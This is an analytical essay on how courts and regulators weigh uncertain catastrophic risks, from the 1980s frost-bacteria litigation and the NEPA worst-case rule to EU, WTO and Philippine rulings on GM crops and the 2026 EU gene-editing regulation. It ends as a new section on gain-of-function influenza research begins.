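Water on a leaf can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing unless something starts ice crystals forming, as some common leaf bacteria do. Frost was costing American farmers between $1 billion and $3 billion a year, according to Pendorf's *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (1985). Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, removed the genetic instructions for starting ice from such bacteria. They hoped that the altered bacteria, sprayed on crops, would displace the natural ones and help the plants survive colder nights.

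The university received NIH money for recombinant DNA research, so the two scientists needed the agency's approval, and they applied in September 1982. Members of the NIH advisory committee worried about the number of test sites (six), the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. The committee voted 7 to 5, with 2 abstentions, to recommend approval, but the director put off a decision. The scientists reapplied with a single site, and in April 1983 the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour. The director approved the test that June. He had already approved two others, of corn at Stanford and of tomato and tobacco plants at Cornell, but technical problems had prevented both. The Berkeley test would be the first deliberate release to go ahead under the agency's guidelines.

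The main fear was that the bacteria would spread beyond the field and establish themselves. Kimball (1985), in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria*, compares the bacteria to species that people have moved to new places. The chestnut blight fungus, which arrived in America by accident, wiped out one kind of forest tree. The damage from the gypsy moth, which someone imported as a possible substitute for the silkworm, is harder to assess because the trees it strips let more light through to those below. The comparison makes harm plausible but doesn't show how likely it was. In 1984, a House of Representatives subcommittee described deliberate releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk".

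### *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*

In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with two other groups and two individuals. In May 1984, about a week before the test was due to start, federal judge John Sirica banned it and barred the NIH from approving any other release by the institutions it funded. The government and the university appealed, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985).

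The judges looked for evidence that the NIH had considered what would happen if the bacteria spread, and found one sentence in the committee's minutes. According to that sentence, insects or the wind might carry some bacteria to nearby sites, but few living cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival. A committee member had copied it almost word for word from the scientists' application. The court objected that the NIH had considered only how many bacteria would escape, not what the survivors might do. Yet in its impact statement for the 1976 guidelines, the NIH had warned that a dangerous organism might multiply and spread even after the experiments stopped.

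This criticism seems right. A small release is much less reassuring for something that reproduces than for a chemical, which becomes more dilute as it travels. The university argued that bacteria without the ice-forming trait already existed in nature, and that chemically produced mutants had done no harm in earlier tests. But the scientists had told the NIH that their strain would be more stable and competitive than the chemical mutants, and the university's lawyer conceded that it probably had the same advantages over the natural bacteria. Those advantages made the new strain promising, but they also made the harmlessness of the other bacteria weaker evidence that it was safe.

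The appeals court kept the ban on the Berkeley test until the NIH completed a proper environmental assessment, including a decision on whether a full impact statement was necessary, but lifted the ban on other approvals. Sirica had thought that the NIH probably had to prepare an impact statement for the 1978 rule change and another for its whole release programme. The appeals judges said that the rule change did not commit the agency to approving any release, since it could still refuse each application, and that careful study of each experiment might be enough. But they told the NIH to consider whether it needed a study of the whole programme, and warned that courts could also block other approvals if they were as poorly reasoned as this one.

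Judge George MacKinnon, one of the three on the panel, agreed with the result but had more sympathy for the scientists. He thought that an experiment with organisms much like those already living in the field seemed to present no risk. He also complained that the foundation had sent no comments when the NIH invited them, and then raised in court what it could have raised with the agency. That complaint is fair. His warning that it would be "a national catastrophe" if such lawsuits crippled genetic engineering is another example of the countervailing risk. His view of the danger may also have been correct, but the NIH had not written down the reasoning that would support it. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence when the committee lacks the relevant specialists, and the House subcommittee had concluded that this committee's expertise limited its ability to judge environmental hazards. Anderson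 had made a similar complaint about Asilomar.

### The field tests of 1987

By 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also issuing permits for such tests. It gave one to Advanced Genetic Sciences for the company's own altered bacteria, and the foundation challenged the permit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), before the federal district court in Washington. The suit did not prevent the test, and in April 1987 the company sprayed its bacteria on strawberry plants at Brentwood, California. A few days later Lindow's group planted treated potatoes at Tulelake, in the north of the state. Vandals damaged both plots. The treated plants suffered less frost damage than untreated ones, and monitoring found that the bacteria spread little beyond the plots.

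As far as anyone can tell, the fear about the Berkeley test was unfounded, and the test took place almost three years late. The injunction caused only part of that delay, and the NIH could have avoided the injunction by writing a competent assessment in 1983. The results are good evidence about the bacteria's survival and short-range spread, but much weaker evidence on the committee's early question about rainfall, which would matter only if farmers sprayed whole regions. Nobody learned the answer to that question, because the altered strain never became a commercial product.

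### The worst-case rule

In *Heckler* the NIH had failed to consider a possible harm. An agency may also consider a harm carefully and still be unable to determine how likely or how bad it is. From 1978 such cases were governed by a regulation of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that Congress created in NEPA. An agency writing an impact statement first had to disclose what information was missing. If that information was essential to the choice and the cost was not exorbitant, the agency had to obtain it. If it could not, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was.

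The worst-case rule was much weaker than maximin, because an agency had to describe the worst outcome but could then accept it. The rule was apparently meant to keep agencies from treating an unknown harm as zero. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1981 guidance gave the example of a power plant whose cooling system might suck in young fish, in numbers nobody could estimate. The agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery, along with less drastic and more probable outcomes. In 1983 a federal appeals court required an analysis of a massive oil spill in Galveston Bay, Texas, even though such a spill was unlikely.

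The most disputed case concerned herbicides. The Bureau of Land Management was spraying forests in western Oregon to clear undergrowth and make conifers grow faster. Scientists disagreed about whether the herbicides could cause cancer, and a court had already ordered the bureau to write a worst-case analysis. Opponents then challenged the one it wrote for the Eugene district. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that analysis inadequate. It held that the bureau had to start from the assumption that the herbicides were not safe and consider a range of worst effects and the likelihood of each.

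The court decided this case together with a second one, about herbicide spraying by the Forest Service. Residents of one Oregon valley had reported miscarriages, birth defects and other illnesses soon after spraying began in 1979. The service did no research of its own and concluded that the herbicides would have no significant effect. The trial judge had stopped only part of each programme, but the appeals court stopped all the spraying until the agencies complied with NEPA.

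### The 1986 replacement

Agencies lobbied for a change, and in 1983 the Council proposed guidance that would have let them ignore harms below some threshold of probability. Critics replied that this would weaken the study of unlikely but disastrous events, and the Council withdrew the guidance. The critics had a good argument, since a threshold is hard to apply when nobody knows the probability.

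The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) then proposed to drop the worst-case rule altogether. It objected mainly that the inquiry had no limit, because "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable to the scenario. For example, a tanker might lose all its oil during a storm, in the breeding season, with the clean-up boats out of service. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, told the Council that the rule had no connection to the disciplines that study uncertainty and that nobody knew how to carry it out. The Council also complained that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful.

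It cited *Save Our Ecosystems* as an example of a court demanding conjecture, because the bureau had said that no credible data linked any dose of the herbicides to cancer. This account omits that the judges rejected the bureau's claim partly because the opponents' expert witnesses had presented evidence against it.

The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) issued the final rule after receiving 184 public comments. It required agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" harms, which it defined to include "impacts which have catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low". But the analysis had to be "supported by credible scientific evidence", "not based on pure conjecture" and "within the rule of reason", the courts' term for a common-sense limit on what an agency must study.

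| When the agency could not obtain the information | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| **What it had to analyse** | A worst case | Reasonably foreseeable harms, by methods that scientists generally accept |
| **Unlikely catastrophes** | Included | Included if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis |
| **Probability** | The agency had to give some indication | The agency could give one, preferably if the data were reliable |
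| **Weighing the need for the project against the harm** | During the study | After the study |

The new rule still required agencies to disclose gaps in information and to fill them when the cost was reasonable. Agencies also had to report credible minority views, as the European Commission would later recommend. The rule applied only to full impact statements, so an agency that could defend a finding of no significant impact did not have to follow it.

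### Rosenbaum's objection

Rosenbaum (1985), in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule*, had criticised the proposal while it was open for comment. He argued that no court had taken "worst" literally, and that judges had asked for reasonable projections and had not required agencies to examine possibilities with no bearing on the decision. He also thought that a possibility sometimes deserves attention even without credible evidence for it. For example, someone who travels to Chicago without a weather forecast has no scientific evidence that it will rain, but should at least consider taking an umbrella.

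The umbrella example is a weaker objection to the proposal than it seems, because the traveller knows that it often rains in Chicago, and Rosenbaum admitted in a footnote that a broad reading of "credible scientific evidence" might include such knowledge. In his better example, a planned power line will expose many people to a form of radiation nobody has studied. Some other forms are harmful, and research would take years and millions of dollars. A sensible official might imagine a bad outcome and add a cheap safeguard, such as health monitoring, but a strict reading of the proposal would let her note the lack of research and proceed without one.

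The Council's final text partly met this objection. In 1985 it had described scientific credibility as a threshold that triggered the agency's duties. In 1986 it agreed with a commenter that missing information triggered them, and that credibility was only the standard for the evidence in the analysis. An agency could therefore no longer cite a lack of credible evidence as a reason to say nothing. But if nobody had done the research, the agency might be able to say little more than that the information was missing.

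The case of the frost bacteria suggests that the rule's reach depends heavily on the word "credible". The history of introduced species and the NIH's own earlier warning would probably have been enough to require a discussion of spread, but an effect on rainfall might have counted as conjecture. The rule works reasonably well for new examples of a known kind of danger. It gives less protection when a danger has no precedent and the only evidence may be a theoretical argument, although the Council did allow "theoretical approaches" that scientists generally accept.

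### *Methow Valley* and the limits of procedure

*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes how the Ninth Circuit continued to require worst-case analyses after 1986. The court held that the 1978 regulation had only codified earlier court decisions, so the Council could not remove the requirement by changing its rules. The Council replied that it had created the requirement itself.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case about a ski resort. The Forest Service had approved a permit for a resort with 16 lifts on a mountain above the Methow Valley, in Washington State. The service predicted that the local mule deer herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%. The Ninth Circuit said that if the service could not get adequate information, it had to analyse the worst case. In 1989 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Robertson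 v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* and accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's 1986 rule.

The justices added that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed" agency action, not unwise action. After a proper study, the service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd. Other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act, might forbid a particular harm, but NEPA would not. By the same logic, NEPA would let an agency take a small chance of a catastrophe if it had described that chance honestly.

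Houck (2020), in *Arbitrary and Capricious*, argues that this ruling reduced NEPA to a ritual and betrayed the legislators who wrote it. He cites a Senate hearing in which the bill's main sponsor agreed that its "lofty declarations" would remain mere declarations without some requirement to act. He also counts 17 Supreme Court cases under the Act, all of which environmental plaintiffs lost. But "ritual" understates the Act's practical effect, because lower courts had stopped the Oregon spraying and the frost experiment on procedural grounds alone. Rosenbaum had observed that many plaintiffs sue over procedure because they hope delay will make an agency abandon a bad project. NEPA thus gave opponents considerable power to delay a project, largely regardless of whether the danger was real.

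### Deference and the end of the regulations

The Supreme Court reduced that power in May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The justices ruled 8–0 that the D.C. Circuit, which had decided *Heckler*, had not given the agency the substantial deference NEPA requires, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Court also held that the agency did not have to study the effects of other projects, separate in time and place, at either end of the line. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight, summed up the courts' role as "Deference", as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court can sometimes leave a project's approval in place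 while the agency repairs a faulty study.

A judge who heard the *Heckler* case today would probably give more weight to the 19–0 vote. The NIH might still lose, because it had given the court almost no reasoning to defer to, but the experiment could perhaps go ahead while the agency wrote its assessment.

The Council's regulations had been binding under an order that President Carter issued in 1977, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Council removed the regulations by an interim rule the next month and received about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on 8 January 2026, on the ground that the Council had no authority to bind other agencies without Carter's order. Rosenbaum had already asked in 1985 whether the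 Council's power came from the statute or only from presidential orders, and in 1989 the Council's chairman, Alan Hill, who had signed the 1986 rule, asked Congress to put the power into law.

The removal covered every version of the regulations, including the 1986 wording on unlikely catastrophes. The Council said it was not reconsidering their substance, so it removed that wording without deciding whether it was sound. Agencies now follow their own procedures, which they write in consultation with the Council. NEPA still requires an environmental assessment when an agency does not know whether a project's effects will be significant, unless the project belongs to an exempt category. But the Council no longer has a binding rule on how agencies should treat a catastrophe that they can neither rule out nor estimate.

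## Genetically modified crops in European, trade and Philippine rulings

In disputes over genetically modified crops, European judges have more often had to decide how much evidence a government needs before it may restrict something, whereas American judges applying NEPA mostly asked whether an agency had studied a possible harm before permitting something. Most of these crops are transgenic, meaning they carry DNA from a species they could not breed with. Bt crops, for instance, have a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain insects. Opponents feared new toxins and allergens in food, harm to useful insects, and the spread of genes to wild plants, where nobody could remove them.

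### How the European Union approves a modified crop

Directive 2001/18, which replaced a 1990 law, forbids anyone to release or sell a genetically modified organism (GMO) in the EU without consent, so the burden of proof lies with the developer. A company first sends a national authority an environmental risk assessment and a plan for monitoring the crop after release. The authority writes a report, and other member states can object. If they do, the Commission asks the EU's scientific advisers for an opinion, drafts a decision and puts it to a vote of the member states. If neither side has the required majority, the Commission can decide alone. Consent lasts at most ten years unless renewed, and a state with new information about a risk can provisionally ban an approved product. A 2003 regulation added a central procedure for food and animal feed, in which the European Food Safety Authority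 (EFSA) assesses the product.

The EU had stopped approving new modified crops after October 1998, before the directive existed. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed this moratorium. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a Bt sweetcorn after the member states had failed to agree. It had lasted more than five years, compared with seven months for the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. The main condition for lifting it was new legislation, so no experiment could have ended it.

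### *Pfizer* and the purely hypothetical risk

The leading European judgment on precaution concerns antibiotics in animal feed rather than crops. Farmers used low doses of virginiamycin to make animals grow faster, while doctors could use related drugs, the streptogramins, to treat human infections. The fear was that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on laws, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, sued, as did Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, one of the other three.

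According to Olivier Segnana (2002) in the *German Law Journal*, a Danish laboratory had warned that resistance could move from animals to people, but it admitted no acute threat because Danish hospitals were not yet using streptogramins. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban and wanted figures on how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats that offered new evidence of transfer, and the committee replied, without giving reasons, that this added nothing.

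The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, ruled in September 2002 that a ban cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". A government needs as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, but not conclusive proof. If it rejects its advisers' opinion, it must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. How much risk society should accept is then a political question, and judges step in only if the government has made a manifest error.

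The court upheld both bans. It cited three studies supporting a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in humans, and stressed that resistance is almost irreversible. The ban on bacitracin zinc had less support, since nobody had asked the committee about it. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the judges accepted inferences from what scientists knew about other antibiotics of the same class. They also agreed with the companies that no authority may demand "zero risk".

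This test is close to the American rule of 1986, which also excluded pure conjecture. It is fairly easy to meet, because evidence for each step of a plausible mechanism may be enough even when nobody can say how often the whole sequence occurs. Segnana approves of leaving the final decision to politicians, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide what risks other people should bear. The ban on virginiamycin also looks reasonable in hindsight. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that the resistant share of one gut bacterium in Danish chickens had fallen from about 66% in 1997 to about 34% in 2000, after Denmark stopped using the drug. That confirms the first step of the mechanism, but it doesn't show how many patients benefited.

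### *EC-Biotech* at the World Trade Organization

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They relied mainly on the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments to complete approval procedures without undue delay and to base restrictions on a risk assessment. It also allows them to restrict a product provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

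The European side denied that a moratorium existed and argued that individual applications had taken time because regulators needed more information. According to the WTO (2006), the panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 until August 2003, when the panel was set up, and that it had caused undue delay. The panel also found undue delay in the handling of 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. It also did not require a risk assessment for the moratorium as a whole, because it regarded the moratorium as a procedural decision, not a health measure.

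The panel was stricter about bans by individual countries. *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, from the Global Farmer Network, a group that supports the technology, lists nine bans on maize, oilseed rape and other crops in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. The EU's own scientific committees had already judged these products acceptable, so its lawyers argued that other scientists had raised legitimate doubts about the assessments and that a cautious government could ban a crop while it waited for better ones. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the panel found that there was enough evidence to carry out a risk assessment. The exception for provisional measures therefore did not apply, and none of the nine bans was based on a proper assessment.

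The panel declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law, but its ruling left less room for precaution than *Pfizer* had. The EU's Council could reject its committee's conclusion by reading the same evidence differently, but under WTO rules a government that distrusts an existing assessment has to produce another. This seems fair to ask of a government with its own scientists. It works less well when the government doubts the method itself, because regulators may have enough data to complete a standard assessment that was never designed to detect the harm in question.

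The EU did not appeal, and approvals resumed slowly. According to the WTO (2010), the EU authorised 34 genetically modified organisms between the start of the panel and December 2010, but the United States complained that it had authorised none since August.

### *Fidenato* and bans on approved crops

Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer in north-eastern Italy, planted MON 810, a Bt maize that the EU had approved in 1998. Italy had asked the Commission in 2013 for an emergency ban, citing new studies by two Italian research institutes. Italy banned cultivation that July, before EFSA had given its opinion on the studies, and prosecutors later charged Fidenato and two other farmers. In September 2013 EFSA reported that nothing in the studies changed its earlier conclusion that the maize was safe.

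Italy relied on the precautionary principle. In September 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the principle could not relax the 2003 regulation's conditions for emergency measures. These require a state to show that a product is evidently "likely to constitute a serious risk" to health or the environment. The judges explained that uncertainty may justify provisional measures for food in general, but a modified crop must pass a full scientific assessment before anyone may sell it.

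The judgment makes sense if the first assessment was good. A regulator that has already demanded evidence of safety should not need to treat every later doubt as if the crop had never been assessed. But the judgment also requires the state to produce much stronger evidence once a crop is on the market, which is when Collingridge thought the useful evidence would begin to appear.

The ruling mattered less to farmers than it might have, because a 2015 directive had already let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or agricultural policy. Many did so, including Italy. If a country's voters simply did not want these crops, such a ban was probably more honest than claiming an emergency on little evidence.

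### *Confédération paysanne* and gene editing

Plant breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then looked for useful ones. Directive 2001/18 counts the resulting plants as GMOs but exempts them from its requirements. Since 2001, gene-editing tools such as CRISPR have allowed scientists to change DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving foreign DNA behind. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups challenged a French rule that extended the exemption to plants made by newer methods. They were particularly concerned about crops that tolerate herbicides.

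The Court of Justice decided the case in July 2018. It relied on the directive's preamble, under which the law should not cover techniques with a long safety record. The newer methods had no such record. The court also accepted the French judges' view that the risks of these methods might resemble those of transgenic crops, because changing a plant's DNA directly could have similar effects and the new tools produced varieties much faster. It therefore held that organisms made by methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 had to meet the full GMO requirements.

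The evidence here was weaker than in *Pfizer*. The court was deciding whether an exemption applied, and it put the burden on those who wanted the new technique exempted, so nobody had to show that a particular edited plant could cause a particular harm. Looking for a safety record is sensible, but the result was odd. Plants bred using radiation, which can cause many unplanned mutations, were exempt, while a plant in which a breeder had deliberately changed a single letter of DNA was regulated, even if the two were identical.

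### Bt eggplant and Golden Rice in the Philippines

Philippine courts used precaution to stop releases that regulators had allowed. Rules the Supreme Court issued in 2010 require judges to apply the precautionary principle when there isn't full scientific certainty about a link between an activity and an environmental effect. The same rules created the writ of kalikasan (Filipino for "nature"), an order against environmental damage that threatens people in at least two cities or provinces.

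The first case concerned field trials of a Bt eggplant that resists a caterpillar Filipino farmers usually fight with heavy spraying. R2HE Info's *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri–Biotech Applications, Inc. v. Greenpeace* records that Greenpeace and others petitioned for the writ in 2012. Expert witnesses disagreed about safety. In December 2015 the Supreme Court permanently stopped the trials because there was both uncertainty and a possibility of serious and irreversible harm. It also found that the government had neglected its own rules on environmental assessment and public participation. In July 2016 the court set its ruling aside without resolving the scientific dispute. It considered the case moot because the permits had expired, as PhilRice's *SC reverses ruling on Bt ‘talong’ tests* reports.

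Opponents next challenged Golden Rice. Scientists gave it genes from maize and a bacterium so that the grain makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found no food-safety problem by 2018, and the Philippine government permitted commercial planting in July 2021. In October 2022 Greenpeace, the farmers' and scientists' group Masipag, and other petitioners asked the Supreme Court to stop both Golden Rice and Bt eggplant. The court issued the writ in April 2023 (Servallos, 2023, *SC issues writ vs GMO golden rice, eggplant*).

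A year later, on 17 April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked both permits. The journalist Jane Bautista reports that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the two crops' effects. The Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024) reports that the order also covered field testing and was to last until the developers had dealt with all safety, health and legal issues. The court modified its decision that August. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which developed the local variety, then asked the Supreme Court to reverse the rulings. The ban on commercial planting was still in place at the time.

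The phrase about certainty comes from the Rio Declaration, which only keeps governments from using doubt as an excuse to delay protective measures. The Court of Appeals treated doubt as a reason to prohibit, a standard that no crop, conventional or modified, could meet. A ban on field tests also prevents some of the research that would reduce the uncertainty. The complaint that officials skipped required procedures was much stronger, and the appropriate remedy for it was a better assessment, as in *Heckler*, the frost bacteria case.

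### The health cost of delay

Two published estimates give some idea of the countervailing risk. Roukayatou Zimmermann and Matin Qaim calculated in 2004 that Golden Rice could bring the Philippines health benefits worth between $16 million and $88 million a year, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies absorbed the beta-carotene. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice in India had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years.

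Both figures depend on Golden Rice being ready and popular. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded well, so opponents could not have caused most of the delay. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children had also fallen from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, which would leave Golden Rice with a smaller benefit. The estimate for India therefore looks too high for the loss caused by regulation alone. The Philippine case after 2021 is clearer, because a court revoked an existing permit. Even a small annual benefit counts against the ban when the petitioners had no comparable estimate of harm.

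### Taleb's argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a writer on probability, and four co-authors reject this sort of comparison in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They argue that cost-benefit analysis suits local, recoverable harms but not ruin, meaning irreversible damage that spreads through a whole system. They treat nuclear power mostly as a local risk, because even a bad accident stays within one region. They argue that modified crops carry a risk of ruin because the plants reproduce, genes can spread, and farmers everywhere may end up growing the same few varieties. Traditional breeding, they say, works in small steps, which leaves time for natural selection to eliminate mistakes.

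They calculate the risk from repeated releases. If each release has an independent chance *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows, however small *p* is.

| Chance of ruin per release | After 100 releases | After 1,000 releases | After 10,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
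| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who plays Russian roulette repeatedly cannot offset his losses with his winnings, because the first loss kills him. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that no finite benefit justifies a repeated risk of this kind, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to introduce the risk.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a modified crop can cause ruin, which is the point in dispute. If no mechanism for ruin exists, *p* is zero and repetition does not raise the risk. To cause ruin, a crop or its genes would have to spread widely, cause severe damage wherever they went, and do so before anyone could respond. Maize can hardly survive without farmers. Some other plants can, and a herbicide-tolerant grass did escape from test plots in Oregon, but an unwanted weed is far less serious than ecological collapse.

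The assumption of independence is also a problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the feared mechanism is real, and that if it is, each release carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin. After 10,000 releases the overall chance of ruin is about 1% rather than nearly 100%, because the mechanism is either real for every release or for none. The formula also requires *p* to stay above some minimum. If the risk began at 1 in 1,000 and halved with every release as people learned, the total would never exceed about 0.2%.

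A 1% chance of ecological ruin would still be intolerable, so the argument still holds after this correction if there is a serious case for the 1%. Taleb and his co-authors reply that complex systems fail in ways nobody predicts, and that critics should not expect them to describe the mechanism in advance. This warning about ignorance is reasonable, but it applies equally to new conventional varieties, imported plants and perhaps a ban itself, if a future crop disease spread faster than ordinary breeders could respond. Without some evidence that modification is more dangerous than the alternatives, a regulator cannot use the ruin argument to decide which of them to prohibit.

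### What trials and reviews can show

Farmers have grown modified crops on a large scale since 1996. In 2010 the European Commission reported on 130 EU-funded projects, which involved more than 500 research groups over 25 years, and concluded that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, examined more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from the modified crops then on sale were less safe than other foods. The committee also compared trends in cancer, diabetes, food allergies and several other conditions in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no differences suggesting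 that the crops had affected the rates of these conditions.

This is strong evidence against a large or common effect on health. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because many animal studies were short and used few animals, and because diets and medical care also differ between continents. The committee did find a real agricultural problem in weeds that had evolved resistance to glyphosate where farmers relied on it too heavily. This harm developed gradually enough for people to see it and respond.

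A good safety record is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. If 30 years without an ecological disaster were our only evidence, the annual chance of one could still be almost 10%, since a risk of that size would produce 30 years without a disaster about 4% of the time. Studies of the individual steps that could lead to a disaster provide better evidence, such as how far pollen carries a gene and whether the gene helps a wild plant survive. The results also apply mainly to the crops people have tested, most of which resist insects or tolerate herbicides. The committee therefore recommended that regulators judge a new plant by its traits and possible hazards rather than by the technique that produced it.

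### The 2026 regulation on new genomic techniques

The EU has now moved partway towards this approach. After the 2018 judgment, national governments asked the Commission for a study, which concluded in 2021 that the GMO rules did not suit many gene-edited plants. One reason was that laboratories cannot tell certain edited plants from natural mutants with the same DNA, so inspectors could not reliably enforce the distinction. The Commission proposed a law in July 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* (2026). The EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026.

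The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), covers plants whose DNA scientists have edited at chosen places or supplemented with material from plants that breeders could cross with them. It creates two categories. A plant belongs to category 1 if it could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, which the regulation defines with numerical limits:

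- Each targeted insertion or substitution can be at most 20 DNA letters long, while a deletion can be any length.
- There can be at most three such changes in any one stretch of DNA that codes for a protein.
- The plant can have at most 20 changes for each copy of its basic chromosome set. Bread wheat, which has six sets, could therefore have up to 120.

Longer insertions are allowed if the DNA comes from the breeders' existing gene pool and does not interrupt one of the plant's own genes in a new way. Authorities check that a plant meets the criteria but do not require the GMO risk assessment. Everything else is category 2 and needs a risk assessment and authorisation, and the data required depend on the plant. Transgenic crops stay under the old rules, as do modified animals, fungi and microbes, which the legislators thought scientists knew less about.

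Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. Herbicide tolerance is excluded because it can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The regulation's preamble acknowledges that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the restriction applies to edited plants and not to conventionally bred plants with the same trait. This repeats the inconsistency of the 2018 judgment on a smaller scale.

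The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the political compromises. Category 1 seed must carry a label and appear in a public database, but food made from it needs no GMO label. Organic farmers cannot use either category, although an unavoidable trace of category 1 material does not break the organic rules. Member states can ban growing category 2 plants. Applicants for category 1 status must declare relevant patents, and the Commission will study whether patents restrict breeders and farmers. Emergency measures remain available for both categories if a plant is likely to pose a serious risk.

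Some scientists think the EU should have gone further. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the excluded traits, the organic ban and the lack of a route for farm animals and microbes among the remaining limitations. Critics on the other side object that counting DNA changes does not measure their effects. They have a point, because one altered letter can disable a gene while a much longer deletion does nothing noticeable. But breeders already sell plants with unexamined mutations, and legislators argue only that equivalent plants should be treated alike. That argument is weakest for a plant near the limit of 20 changes, since conventional breeding might produce each change separately but almost never all of them together.

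The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after *Confédération paysanne* (European Commission, 2026). Until then, gene-edited plants in both categories remain subject to the existing GMO rules. In September 2026, the Commission collected evidence for the detailed rules on verifying category 1 plants and authorising category 2 plants, and it scheduled a conference on implementation for 3 December.

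## Enhanced pathogens and mirror life

Critics of modified crops struggled to describe how a crop could cause a global catastrophe, but the mechanism for influenza is familiar because natural strains have caused several pandemics. People disagree about whether gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new and sometimes more dangerous properties, could start another. Supporters of the research want to learn which natural strains are close to becoming pandemic so governments can prepare.

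### The ferret experiments and the 2014 pause

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his group had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but did not spread reliably from person to person. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment.

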